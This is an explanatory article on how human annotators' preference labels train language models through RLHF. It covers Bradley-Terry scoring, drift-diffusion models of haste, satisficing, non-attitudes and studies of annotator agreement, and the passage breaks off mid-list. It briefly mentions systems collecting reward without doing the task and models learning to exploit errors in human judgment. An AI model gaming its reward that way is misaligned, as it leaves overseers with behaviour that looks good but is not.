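# The cognitive limits of human annotators who judge AI outputs for training

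## What annotators judge and how their answers train a model

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. A model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It can then write fluently, but it also reproduces harmful or useless material from that text, so developers adjust its behaviour. Part of this adjustment relies on annotators, people who judge, usually for pay, which of the model's outputs are better, safer or more appropriate. The developer then trains the model to produce more of what the annotators favoured.

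In a typical task, an annotator chooses the better of two answers that the model has written to the same question. Suppose a user writes, "My mother is 78 and takes warfarin. She keeps forgetting doses. Should she take two the next day? And how do I get her to let me manage her pills?" Both answers are five paragraphs long. Answer A is warm and well organised, and its third paragraph recommends a double dose after a missed day. Answer B is drier. It warns against doubling the dose, refers the user to the clinic that prescribed the drug, and spends two paragraphs on the mother's right to run her own affairs.

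To do that properly, the annotator reads ten paragraphs and keeps the first five in mind while reading the rest. The annotator also has to notice the important claims and check them, because warfarin thins the blood and too much of it can cause serious bleeding. The annotator then weighs trade-offs, such as warmth against accuracy, or a direct answer against the risk of a model acting as a doctor. The developer's guidelines may cover length, tone and medical advice without covering this case, so the annotator guesses what the developer would want. Finally, the annotator clicks on one response, and the preference label records only whether that was A or B.

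### From a choice to a trained model

The standard procedure for using such labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, annotators rank or compare outputs by some criterion, such as which is less harmful. Second, if several annotators have judged the same outputs, the developer combines their verdicts, perhaps by majority. Third, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that learns from the verdicts to score any output. Fourth, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to favor answers that score higher. A variant, direct preference optimization, keeps the annotator's job the same but trains the language model directly on the preference labels, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

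The reward model can score answers that nobody has read, so a label influences scores well beyond the pair of answers it came from. An annotator's choice on the warfarin question helps set the scores of answers about other drugs. It may also affect the scores of answers on unrelated subjects that share the preferred answer's tone or layout.

Developers turned to human feedback because they could not write the goal down. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) give the example of choosing a reward function for a household robot, and point out that hand-written rewards can encourage systems to collect the reward without doing the task. They trace RLHF to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring a system's objective from comparisons between behaviours instead of numerical rewards. Another advantage of comparisons, they write,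 is that the person giving feedback need not be able to do the task well. For example, someone who could not write a good wedding speech can often tell which of two is better.

That advantage holds where quality is easier to recognise than to produce. It may fail for the warfarin item, because a person who could not have written a safe answer may not recognise an unsafe one. Kaufmann and colleagues themselves list, among the disputed points about RLHF, the worry that a model may learn to exploit errors in human judgment.

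### The score behind the choice

Annotators give choices and a reward model gives scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. If output A has the score rA and output B the score rB, the chance that an annotator picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since exp(−0.8) is about 0.45 and 1/1.45 is 0.69, the formula predicts that A wins 69% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 also give 69%.

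In training, the developer starts with the annotators' choices and uses the formula to find the scores that make those choices most probable. If 100 annotators compare the same two answers and 69 pick A, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 69/31, or about 0.8. When a pair has only one label, the reward model has to learn from many different pairs which features preferred answers tend to have.

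The size of each correction depends on how surprising the label is. When the predicted chance of A is 69%, a choice of A pushes the two scores apart with a weight of 0.31, and a choice of B pulls them together with a weight of 0.69. If the predicted chance is 88%, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88. An annotator who carelessly picks the worse answer in an obvious pair therefore moves the scores more than one who picks the better answer.

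All this assumes that each output has one stable score, which every annotator's choices reflect with some noise. But a figure of 69% can arise in different ways. Every annotator may lean slightly towards A and pick it 69 times in 100. Or 69% of them may firmly believe that A is better while the other 31% firmly believe that B is. Or 38% may have read both answers and preferred A, while the other 62% guessed and split evenly. The fitted score difference is 0.8 in all three cases.

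Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that this practice assumes the annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and combining the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. They think the approach works tolerably when annotators understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons with a clear difference in quality plausibly meet those conditions. They also accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on, but they object that the formula cannot distinguish that person from someone who has no preference, or from someone whose answers depend on the wording or the order on the screen.

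### Human labels in 2026

Preference labels are now one of several sources of reward. For some tasks, a program can check the output, for example by running tests on code or verifying a formal proof. A model can learn such tasks by trial and error without annotators.

Most work has no test of that kind. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes how the industry began to make one. Developers had begun to worry that chatbots trained on people's ratings were good at sounding clever but still too unreliable to be of much use. Programming was the exception because a machine can run the code, but no comparable test shows whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good. So the companies paid professionals billions of dollars in all to write down what makes work good. Several hundred people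 worked on one project, where each task took hours. They wrote questions that a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made it ideal.

A list of that sort is a rubric. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) formally defines a rubric as a set of criteria for one prompt, each covering a distinct aspect of quality such as factual correctness or tone. In the system it describes, one model writes the rubric and another uses it to judge two responses. This is a form of AI feedback, in which a model does the judging that an annotator would otherwise do. The system still depends on preference labels, because training rewards both models for arriving at the choice recorded in a set of labelled pairs. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*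 (2026) uses a similar method for long research reports. Human preferences supplied the main signal for training the model that writes the rubrics, and scores from a language model played a supporting part. In systems like these, people's errors can enter through the rubric as well as through a direct choice between answers.

The laboratories' own documents confirm that people still do this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists the tasks of its crowd workers as "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic says the later training stages aim to make the model behave in line with its constitution, a document describing the values Anthropic wants it to have. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the EU market, includes preference data from reinforcement learning and states that chats users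 have rated with thumbs buttons may also be used.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) likewise lists human-preference data, along with problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and mentions "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback". The card does not define "critic", which in this field usually means a model that assesses outputs. Google (2026) still listed human-preference data in its own EU summary in July 2026.

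OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is less specific than Anthropic's summary. It covers data that the company and its vendors create, some of it with experienced professionals, as well as users' interactions and synthetic data from earlier models. It has no entry for preference labels, so it is unclear whether OpenAI used them for this model. Neither summary gives the number of human judgments or their weight against other signals. Some leading laboratories clearly still use human labels, but they have not made public how much of a model's behaviour those labels account for.

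According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI, hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Some contractors are specialists. A dermatologist can earn up to $250 an hour and a poet up to $150. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes the work as self-contained tasks in which contractors evaluate, correct or generate data. Much of the work does not need a specialist. The content marketer whom 凤凰网 follows spent two days on ideal answers and criteria, then moved to a project grading conversations between a chatbot and its users on tone and on how well the chatbot followed instructions.

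Automatic checks also change which judgments fall to people. Tasks with a checkable answer are the easiest to hand to a program, so the tasks left to people tend to lack a clear test. Ghafouri and colleagues see a related shift in alignment work, where annotators increasingly judge value-laden, abstract or unfamiliar matters.

### Comparing, checking facts and judging norms

With a single click on the warfarin item, an annotator answers at least three kinds of question, and may be good at one kind and poor at another.

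To compare two answers, an annotator has to keep both in mind and reach an overall verdict, deciding, for example, how much a clear layout makes up for a missing detail. This is easy for two short replies to a simple request. It gets harder as the answers get longer and when each is better in some respects.

To check facts, an annotator needs to know the subject already or have time to look it up. Comparing two answers about whether a patient may double a dose of warfarin won't show whether either is correct, and answers that agree may share the same mistake. Coyne similarly argues that an annotator who supplies evidence on a factual matter needs some credentials, such as expertise or first-hand knowledge.

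When annotators judge norms, they judge what the model ought to say, such as whether it should help a son or daughter take charge of a parent's medicines or first ask what the parent wants. They cannot look up the answer in a reference book. Often it is unclear even whose view they should give, since the guidelines may call for the company's, the public's or the annotator's own.

The preference label merges all of this. Suppose the annotator misses the dosing error and picks A for its warmth. Training then raises the score of the whole answer, including the bad advice, because the label doesn't show that the choice was based on tone. Many labels on other pairs may later separate warmth from error, provided that the two don't keep occurring together. Coyne's main recommendation is to split annotation into separate dimensions and design the procedure for each around what the annotator is meant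 to contribute.

### Reliability, validity and chance

Developers most often assess the quality of labels by measuring their consistency. A judgment is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. Test-retest consistency is how often one annotator gives the same answer to the same item on a later occasion, and inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same answer to the same item. Reliability is distinct from validity, which is whether a judgment measures what it is supposed to measure.

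An annotator who always picks the longer answer is perfectly reliable. A team of such annotators would agree on every pair of unequal length, but their labels would record length. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may answer consistently for months, so giving them the same items again will not reveal that each is measuring something real that differs from what the developer had in mind.

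Raw agreement can also flatter. Two people who toss coins over a choice between A and B will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the agreement that chance leaves open the annotators actually achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of pairs and each picks A half the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.46. They would get the same kappa if they truly agreed on 46% of pairs and guessed at random on the rest. The correction is larger when one answer is common. If both annotators label 90% of outputs harmless, chance alone gives 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two annotators.

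The accuracy implied by a given kappa depends on whether annotators err independently. If every pair has a right answer and two annotators err independently, 73% agreement means each is right about 84% of the time. If they err together, for instance because both trust a confident tone, they can agree on nearly everything and be wrong on much of it. On normative questions, there may be no right answer for agreement to indicate. Coyne argues that agreement measures are suitable when annotators track a common standard, but not when the aim is to record the range of views in a population, because disagreement is then part of the finding.

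High agreement is therefore weak evidence that annotators can do the task, and low agreement does not show which part of the task was too hard. To find out which demands exceed what people can do, researchers need evidence on each one separately. They also need to know how the answer changes with the length of the texts, the time allowed, the annotator's knowledge of the subject, and whether there is an answer that anyone could check.

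## What the psychology of judgment predicts

Psychologists and survey researchers were studying difficult, hurried and unfamiliar judgments long before companies trained language models on them. Their theories apply to anyone choosing between two answers, and each leads to a testable prediction about preference labels. Some predict random error, which pulls the split between A and B towards 50/50 but leaves the better answer ahead if enough people judge the pair. Others predict systematic error, in which case collecting more labels only makes a developer more confident in the wrong scores.

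### Settling for a good-enough answer

In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued that limited time, knowledge and ability to calculate keep people from examining every option and picking the best. He called this condition bounded rationality. He proposed that people instead set a standard and take the first option that meets it, which he called satisficing. Someone selling a house, for example, may settle on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it, without trying to forecast later offers.

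In *Satisficing*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) applied the idea to surveys. They hypothesized that respondents often choose a merely satisfactory answer when finding the best one would take a lot of thought and motivation. To answer a question properly, a person has to understand it, search memory, combine what comes to mind and fit the result to the options. In weak satisficing, people search and combine carelessly or with a bias. In strong satisficing, they skip both steps and pick something that looks reasonable. Survey researchers expect more satisficing when the question is harder and when the respondent is less able or less motivated.

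Common shortcuts in surveys include choosing the first acceptable option, giving the same rating to a string of different things and saying "don't know". Annotators can take similar shortcuts. An annotator who finds answer A acceptable may skim B for an obvious fault, see none and choose A. An annotator scoring answers on five scales may give fours throughout. A forced choice between A and B removes the "don't know" option, so an annotator who would have used it instead produces a label that looks like any other.

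The theory therefore predicts that annotators will reduce their effort on the items that need it most. On the warfarin question, checking the dosing advice takes much longer than noticing the tone.

Some of these shortcuts do less damage than others. A developer can show the two answers in random order, which turns a habit of choosing the first one into random error. Shuffling does not help against a habit of choosing the longer or more confident answer, because length and confidence are properties of the answers themselves.

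### What an annotator can hold in mind

Working memory is the small store in which people keep information while they use it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items, and later researchers lowered the estimate to about four when people cannot rehearse or group the material. An item can be large if the person knows the subject. A pharmacist may remember "correct advice on a missed dose" as one item, while a layperson has to remember four separate sentences.

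If each of the ten paragraphs in the warfarin example makes three claims, the annotator has thirty claims to compare. The text stays on the screen, so the annotator can reread it instead of remembering every claim, but rereading takes time. An annotator who is satisficing will probably reduce the first answer to an impression, such as "friendly and thorough", and compare the second answer with that. This impression preserves features that are visible at a glance or run through the whole text, including length, layout, tone and confidence, but it can easily leave out one wrong sentence in the third paragraph.

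The same dosing error should lose an answer fewer votes when it is one sentence in five paragraphs than when it is one of two sentences. Labels should also depend more on surface features as answers get longer. Splitting the task into smaller parts should help if memory is the obstacle, but it should do little for an annotator who does not know that a double dose of warfarin is dangerous.

### Speed against accuracy

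The drift-diffusion model, the standard mathematical account of quick choices between two options, makes it easier to work out how much haste harms judgment. In this model, people gather evidence over time, keep a running total of how much it favors one option over the other, and stop when the total passes a threshold (*The Drift Diffusion Model*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

The total starts at zero. Evidence pushes it towards the better answer at an average rate v, called the drift, while random noise of size s knocks it up and down. There is a bound at distance a on either side of zero. If the total reaches the bound on the better answer's side first, the person chooses correctly, and if noise carries it to the opposite bound first, the person chooses the worse answer. Two formulas follow:

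P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. If v = 0.5, s = 1 and a = 1, the person chooses correctly 73% of the time and takes 0.92 time units on average. Raising a to 2 increases accuracy by 15 percentage points, to 88%, but more than triples the average time, to 3.05 units. The table adds a narrower and a wider bound, and a second pair of answers whose difference in quality is much clearer.

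| Bound a | Close pair (v = 0.5): correct | Close pair: time | Clear pair (v = 2): correct | Clear pair: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 | 88% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 88% | 3.05 | over 99% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 95% | 5.43 | over 99% | 1.50 |

Difficulty and haste affect different variables in the formulas. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) report in *The Diffusion Decision Model* that the difficulty of a stimulus affects the quality of the information used to decide, which corresponds to v, while instructions to be fast or accurate affect how much information people require, which corresponds to a. When an annotator hurries through a close pair, both v and a are low.

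When two answers are equally good, the drift rate v is zero and the annotator is equally likely to choose either one, but the decision takes longer on average than for any other pair with the same bound. Careful annotators can therefore be expected to spend the most time on pairs where their choice matters least.

### How haste flattens a preference

The formula for accuracy has the same logistic form as the Bradley-Terry model. The two match if

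rA − rB = 2av/s²

where A is the better answer. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use this relation to build reward models, and note that their version of the diffusion model reduces exactly to Bradley-Terry when a developer ignores the time taken. In the close pair above, the fitted score difference is 1 when annotators use a bound of 1, and 2 when they use a bound of 2. The answers are the same in both cases, and only the annotators' patience has changed.

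Hurrying does little harm if all annotators hurry equally. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out that a bound common to all annotators acts as a common "temperature" in Bradley-Terry, a factor that makes every choice more or less random. Hurrying then shrinks all the score differences in proportion and leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.

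Haste is worse when annotators rush some kinds of answers more than others. Suppose they use a bound of 2 for short answers but a bound of 1 for long answers, which tire them. An improvement that gives a drift of 0.5 in both cases then counts for 2 points in a short answer and 1 point in a long one. The reward model learns that quality matters half as much in long answers, although no annotator believes that.

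Researchers also cannot tell from the label alone whether an annotator was hasty or had a weak preference. An annotator with v = 0.5 and a = 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, and so does a more patient annotator with a weaker preference (v = 0.25 and a = 2). The first takes 0.92 units of time to decide, and the second takes 3.70, four times as long. Sawarni and colleagues and Echenique and colleagues both propose recording response times for similar reasons, and Echenique and colleagues observe that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include them.

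The drift depends on what the annotator counts as evidence, which so far has favoured the better answer. An annotator who attends to warmth and layout but misses the advice to double the dose drifts towards the dangerous answer. With v = −0.5, that annotator is right 27% of the time at a bound of 1 and 12% of the time at a bound of 2. This error is systematic, unlike the random error that haste alone produces. Taking more time makes it more likely, unless the annotator uses that time to look for different evidence.

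These figures are only illustrations, because the model wasn't designed for tasks like reading ten paragraphs. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998) write in *Modeling Response Times for Two Choice Decisions* that it applies mainly to tasks people answer in under a second, and that much longer decisions probably involve several attempts. The standard version assumes that evidence builds up at a constant rate over the second or two that a decision takes (Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues, 2016, *Diffusion Decision Model*). But evidence about a long answer arrives unevenly, and one sentence can reverse it. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on choices between images, and caution that the time people need to take in the material, roughly constant for images, may vary with the text. It is safer to rely on the direction of the effect, that people who stop earlier make more errors and record weaker preferences,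 than on the exact curve.

### Answers without opinions

All of this assumes that the annotator has a preference. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse gave reasons to doubt that people who answer a question always have an opinion on it. He used a study in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. He estimated from voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would do so, but he had no repeated interviews with them.

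The pattern of changes made it unlikely that people had simply changed their minds. If opinions shift gradually, an answer from two years ago should predict today's answer better than one from four years ago. Converse found that both predicted it equally well. He showed that the only plausible simple explanation was a mixture of two groups, one with perfectly stable opinions and another that answered at random. This explanation fitted the data almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power. It fitted other questions somewhat less well, and for those he supposed that a small third group had really changed sides.

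Suppose, under the two-group account, that 30% of people have a stable opinion and the other 70% toss a coin each time. Then 30% plus half of 70%, or 65%, will give the same answer twice, which matches Converse's 13 in 20. On the housing and power question, he estimated that under 20% of the electorate had real opinions.

To check whether badly written questions explained the unstable answers, Converse looked at people who had expressed concern about an issue elsewhere in the interview without being asked about it. Their answers to the same questions were much more stable, nearly matching party loyalty, the steadiest attitude in the study. Stability also fell as the subjects became more remote from daily life, from jobs to the handling of foreign policy. Converse concluded that extreme instability goes with a lack of information, or at least of interest.

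Many annotators have presumably never considered how a chatbot should weigh an elderly woman's independence against her safety. The theory predicts that some of them will choose a response anyway, and will choose differently if asked again next month. Bradley-Terry scores cannot reveal this guessing. Repeating the item would show that some annotators are guessing, but would not reliably show which ones, since someone choosing between two responses at random gives the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time.

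Converse's percentages do not carry over directly to annotation. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply his work to RLHF, accept that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract policy question. They expect non-attitudes mainly where annotators judge values or unfamiliar topics.

### Preferences formed on the spot

Someone can also have real reasons for an answer without having a settled preference. In a 1995 article on the construction of preference, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no complete ranking of the options in their heads, and instead build a preference when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time.

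The best-known evidence comes from experiments on gambling that Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of winning $4 and another offers a 20% chance of winning $18, so that both are worth $3.60 on average. Many people choose to play the safer bet but then put a higher price on the long shot, which is inconsistent with each bet having a fixed value to them. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. A common explanation is that setting a price draws attention to the size of the prize, because both are sums of money.

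Wording has a similar effect. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the finding that people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate".

The psychology of judgment predicts that preference labels will depend partly on the form of the task. An annotator might choose the safe warfarin answer in a direct comparison but score the warm one higher for helpfulness. A reminder about friendly tone at the top of the screen could also change the annotator's choice, and if every annotator sees that reminder, the error is systematic.

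Repeating the same question may not reveal the problem, because the same screen tends to bring the same considerations to mind. A developer would have to change the wording or layout, keep the AI's answers the same, and see whether the annotator's choice changes. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that constructed preferences still carry some information about which considerations the annotator weighs, but that they do not transfer cleanly to new contexts.

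### Comparing instead of scoring

If the form of the task matters, developers need a reason to ask for comparisons in preference to scores. The classic one goes back to the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who published his law of comparative judgment in 1927. In his account, an item makes a slightly different impression each time a person considers it, and the impressions vary around an average. A person who compares two items picks the one with the stronger impression at that moment. From how often A beats B, a researcher can work out how far apart the averages are, without asking anyone for a number:

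P(A over B) = Φ((mA − mB) / √(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB))

The m terms are the average impressions, the σ terms measure how much each impression fluctuates, and ρ is the correlation between the fluctuations. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. When the fluctuations are independent and equally large for every item, the curve is very close to the Bradley-Terry curve.

Comparing two answers can be easier than scoring them separately because the fluctuations in an annotator's impressions are correlated. An annotator in a strict mood marks everything down. If that annotator scores A today and someone more lenient scores B tomorrow, their difference in strictness affects the result. When one annotator compares A and B side by side, the mood affects both and cancels out. Suppose the average impressions of A and B differ by 0.5 and each impression fluctuates with a standard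 deviation of 1. The better answer is then rated higher 64% of the time if the fluctuations are independent and 79% of the time if their correlation is 0.8.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020), a paper on evaluating computer-generated text, cites studies in which people were faster and agreed with one another more when making comparisons than when giving ratings.

The advantage depends on the two answers being alike. The warfarin answers differ on several dimensions, and an annotator's sense of what matters may shift from moment to moment. B looks better and A looks worse when safety matters most to the annotator, and the reverse happens when warmth does. If these opposite fluctuations have a correlation of −0.5, the better answer wins only 61% of the time, slightly less often than with separate, independent judgments.

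Comparisons across many dimensions can also go in circles. Suppose an annotator prefers whichever answer wins on more of three criteria, and that three answers rank as follows:

| | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | best | worst | middle |
| Answer B | middle | best | worst |
| Answer C | worst | middle | best |

An annotator who always prefers the answer that wins on more qualities can still choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. This happens if A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and warmth, and C beats A on warmth and brevity. No set of scores can then put each winner above the answer it beat. Given only these three labels, the Bradley-Terry model assigns all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

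Amidei proposes using such cycles to measure an annotator's consistency, but warns that the method is less suitable when the criterion is as general as "overall quality", because people may judge different pairs on different aspects. The method also detects little when annotators must pick one output from each pair, since an annotator who tosses a coin for each of three pairs avoids a cycle in six of the eight possible outcomes.

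### Why many labels may still be good

None of these theories implies that annotators generally fail. An annotator can see that one answer is in the wrong language or refuses a harmless request without tracking thirty claims. In the diffusion model, an annotator with a bound of 0.5 picks the better answer of the clear pair 88% of the time and needs 0.19 time units. Reaching the same accuracy on the close pair takes 16 times as long. *ResponseRank*, a 2025 paper on learning the strength of preferences, relies on this property when it treats faster choices as a sign of larger differences in value.

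The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have argued since the 1990s that shortcuts using one or two good cues can be as accurate as more elaborate reasoning. If the answer that refers a patient to a clinic is the safer one in 80% of medical pairs, an annotator who looks only for the referral will be right 80% of the time, compared with 73% for someone who weighs everything in a close pair and stops at a bound of 1. But the shortcut works only while the cue predicts quality, and training may weaken that link if a model learns to add the referral without removing the bad advice.

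A majority vote among several hurried annotators can also offset their individual errors. If five annotators each have a 73% chance of being right about the close pair and err independently, their majority is right 88% of the time. One patient annotator reaches the same accuracy in about two-thirds of their combined time, but five quick judgments may be easier to obtain. If all five attend to the wrong features and each has only a 27% chance of being right, their majority is right only 12% of the time.

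Converse also found that people who cared about an issue gave stable answers to questions that others seemed to answer at random. Annotators who know or care about a subject may likewise have real preferences where a general pool would guess, and those who know the subject need to hold less in mind.

How reliably annotators judge therefore depends heavily on which pairs a developer sends them. A crude model makes obvious mistakes, so almost anyone can spot the better of two answers. A capable model's answers are more likely to be fluent, plausible and similar in quality, so as models improve, more of the comparisons left to annotators should resemble the close pair.

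## Whether annotators' answers are consistent

If better models produce pairs of responses that are closer in quality, two annotators should often disagree about which response is better, and one annotator should sometimes choose differently when shown the same pair again. Developers often measure agreement between annotators, but they seldom show anyone the same pair twice. Without repeats, they cannot tell whether annotators disagree because they hold different views or because they are unsure of their own.

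### How often two annotators agree

Early agreement rates were modest. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that its annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In the same year, Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a large public set of comparisons for training a helpful and harmless assistant. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators 63% of the time. The two rates correspond to kappas, which correct for chance agreement, of roughly 0.46 and 0.26. When Wu had 50 people judge HH-RLHF pairs, their choices matched the recorded label only 56% of the time.

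Agreement has not risen steadily since then. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, includes a check in which people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs. They could choose A, B or a tie, so they would agree by chance less often than with two options. But each pair came from two different models, and agreement would be easy if one model were much better than the other.

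Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found much lower agreement in two other datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Their paper, *Diverging Preferences*, uses the individual judgments from both datasets, whose publishers had previously released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the difference between two answers' scores was treated as the preference. Kappa, weighted to penalise opposite verdicts more than near misses, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

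At the other extreme, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports almost perfect agreement. Nine people rated 300 replies, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967, where 1 means their ratings rise and fall exactly together.

A correlation like this depends on how much the replies differ in quality as well as on how careful the raters are. If each rating is the reply's true quality plus an independent error, 0.967 means that the variance of quality is about 29 times the variance of the errors. If the same nine people rated replies whose quality had a fifth of the standard deviation, and their errors stayed the same size, the correlation would drop to 0.54. An agreement rate therefore applies to a group of people rating a particular set of items, and developers cannot assume it holds for harder items.

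### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues counted the pairs of responses on which annotators took opposite sides, excluding those where everyone was neutral or had only a slight preference. The counted pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators thought one response was significantly better while others thought the other was. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with high disagreement, so anyone who measured agreement on that release would have overestimated it.

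To find the causes, the researchers read 100 of these pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of cause. Three of the researchers then assigned causes to 50 more pairs from each dataset. The table lists the more common causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns need not add up to 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
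| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators come from individual preferences, not mistakes. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer was 356 words long while the other was 53. Two annotators can read both answers carefully and still disagree because one wants factors to consider and the other wants a quick reply.

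The researchers' evidence makes it unlikely that carelessness explains all the disagreement, but it does not fully support that conclusion. They inferred the causes by reading each pair themselves, and they agreed with one another only moderately (kappa just under 0.6). A difference in length is easy to see in a pair even if it did not decide anyone's vote. Errors also contributed to up to a quarter of the cases, and the researchers note that annotators can find errors hard to detect.

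An annotator who chose the long necklace answer may have a lasting taste for detail, or may have liked it only that day. In the second case, the disagreement would reflect a preference constructed on the spot, as Slovic described, and the annotator might choose differently a week later.

### Searching old datasets for repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases in which one person had rated the same or nearly the same item more than once, to test how consistent individual annotators are.

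*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. A participant typed an opening message, received replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two alternative replies to each further message.

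The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), contains ratings of users' requests instead of models' replies. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed ratings from 100 annotators, who had judged how harmful each request was on a scale from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to pair items that were similar in meaning and had been rated by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. They also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs and the typical PluriHarms annotator on 37%.

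These rates overstate how often people contradict themselves, partly because of the threshold. The researchers chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores. If shifts follow a normal curve, about a third of them exceed one standard deviation, however small the shifts are. A threshold chosen this way will produce a high rate of inconsistency in almost any group. With a threshold of two standard deviations for each annotator, the rate fell from 54% to 21% in a larger pool of PRISM pairs and from 37% to 15% in a larger PluriHarms pool.

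The matching was also loose. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, only 65 involved identical replies, and in 21 of those the replies came from different models. In the other 71 pairs, the replies differed at least slightly, so the participant may have had a reason to score them differently.

The 56% figure for the typical PRISM annotator appears to come from a much larger pool than the 683 pairs. An appendix lists 43,933 similar pairs for about 1,400 annotators, or roughly 31 each. Annotators held about five conversations each, so few could have typed enough near-identical messages to produce 31 pairs. But they rated several replies to every message, so the larger pool probably includes pairs of different replies to the same message. If so, an annotator who gave a good reply 80 and a poor one 40 would count as inconsistent.

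In PluriHarms, all 673 observations come from just seven pairs of requests, and the researchers judged that four of the pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating. In one of those four, the milder request asked how a school records and shares grades, and the other asked what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. The four pairs supply 392 of the observations. In 106 of these, the annotator rated the request that the researchers considered worse more than 15 points higher, as they thought a sensible person would. An appendix classes those 106 answers as consistent, but the total of 240 inconsistencies includes them.

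### The 44 repeated replies

The strictest part of the PRISM analysis covers 44 cases in which one person scored identical replies, from the same model to the same message, at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One participant scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by the apparent reason for the change:

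- They classed 25 as non-attitudes, because they could not imagine a preference that would explain the scores. The greeting is one of these.
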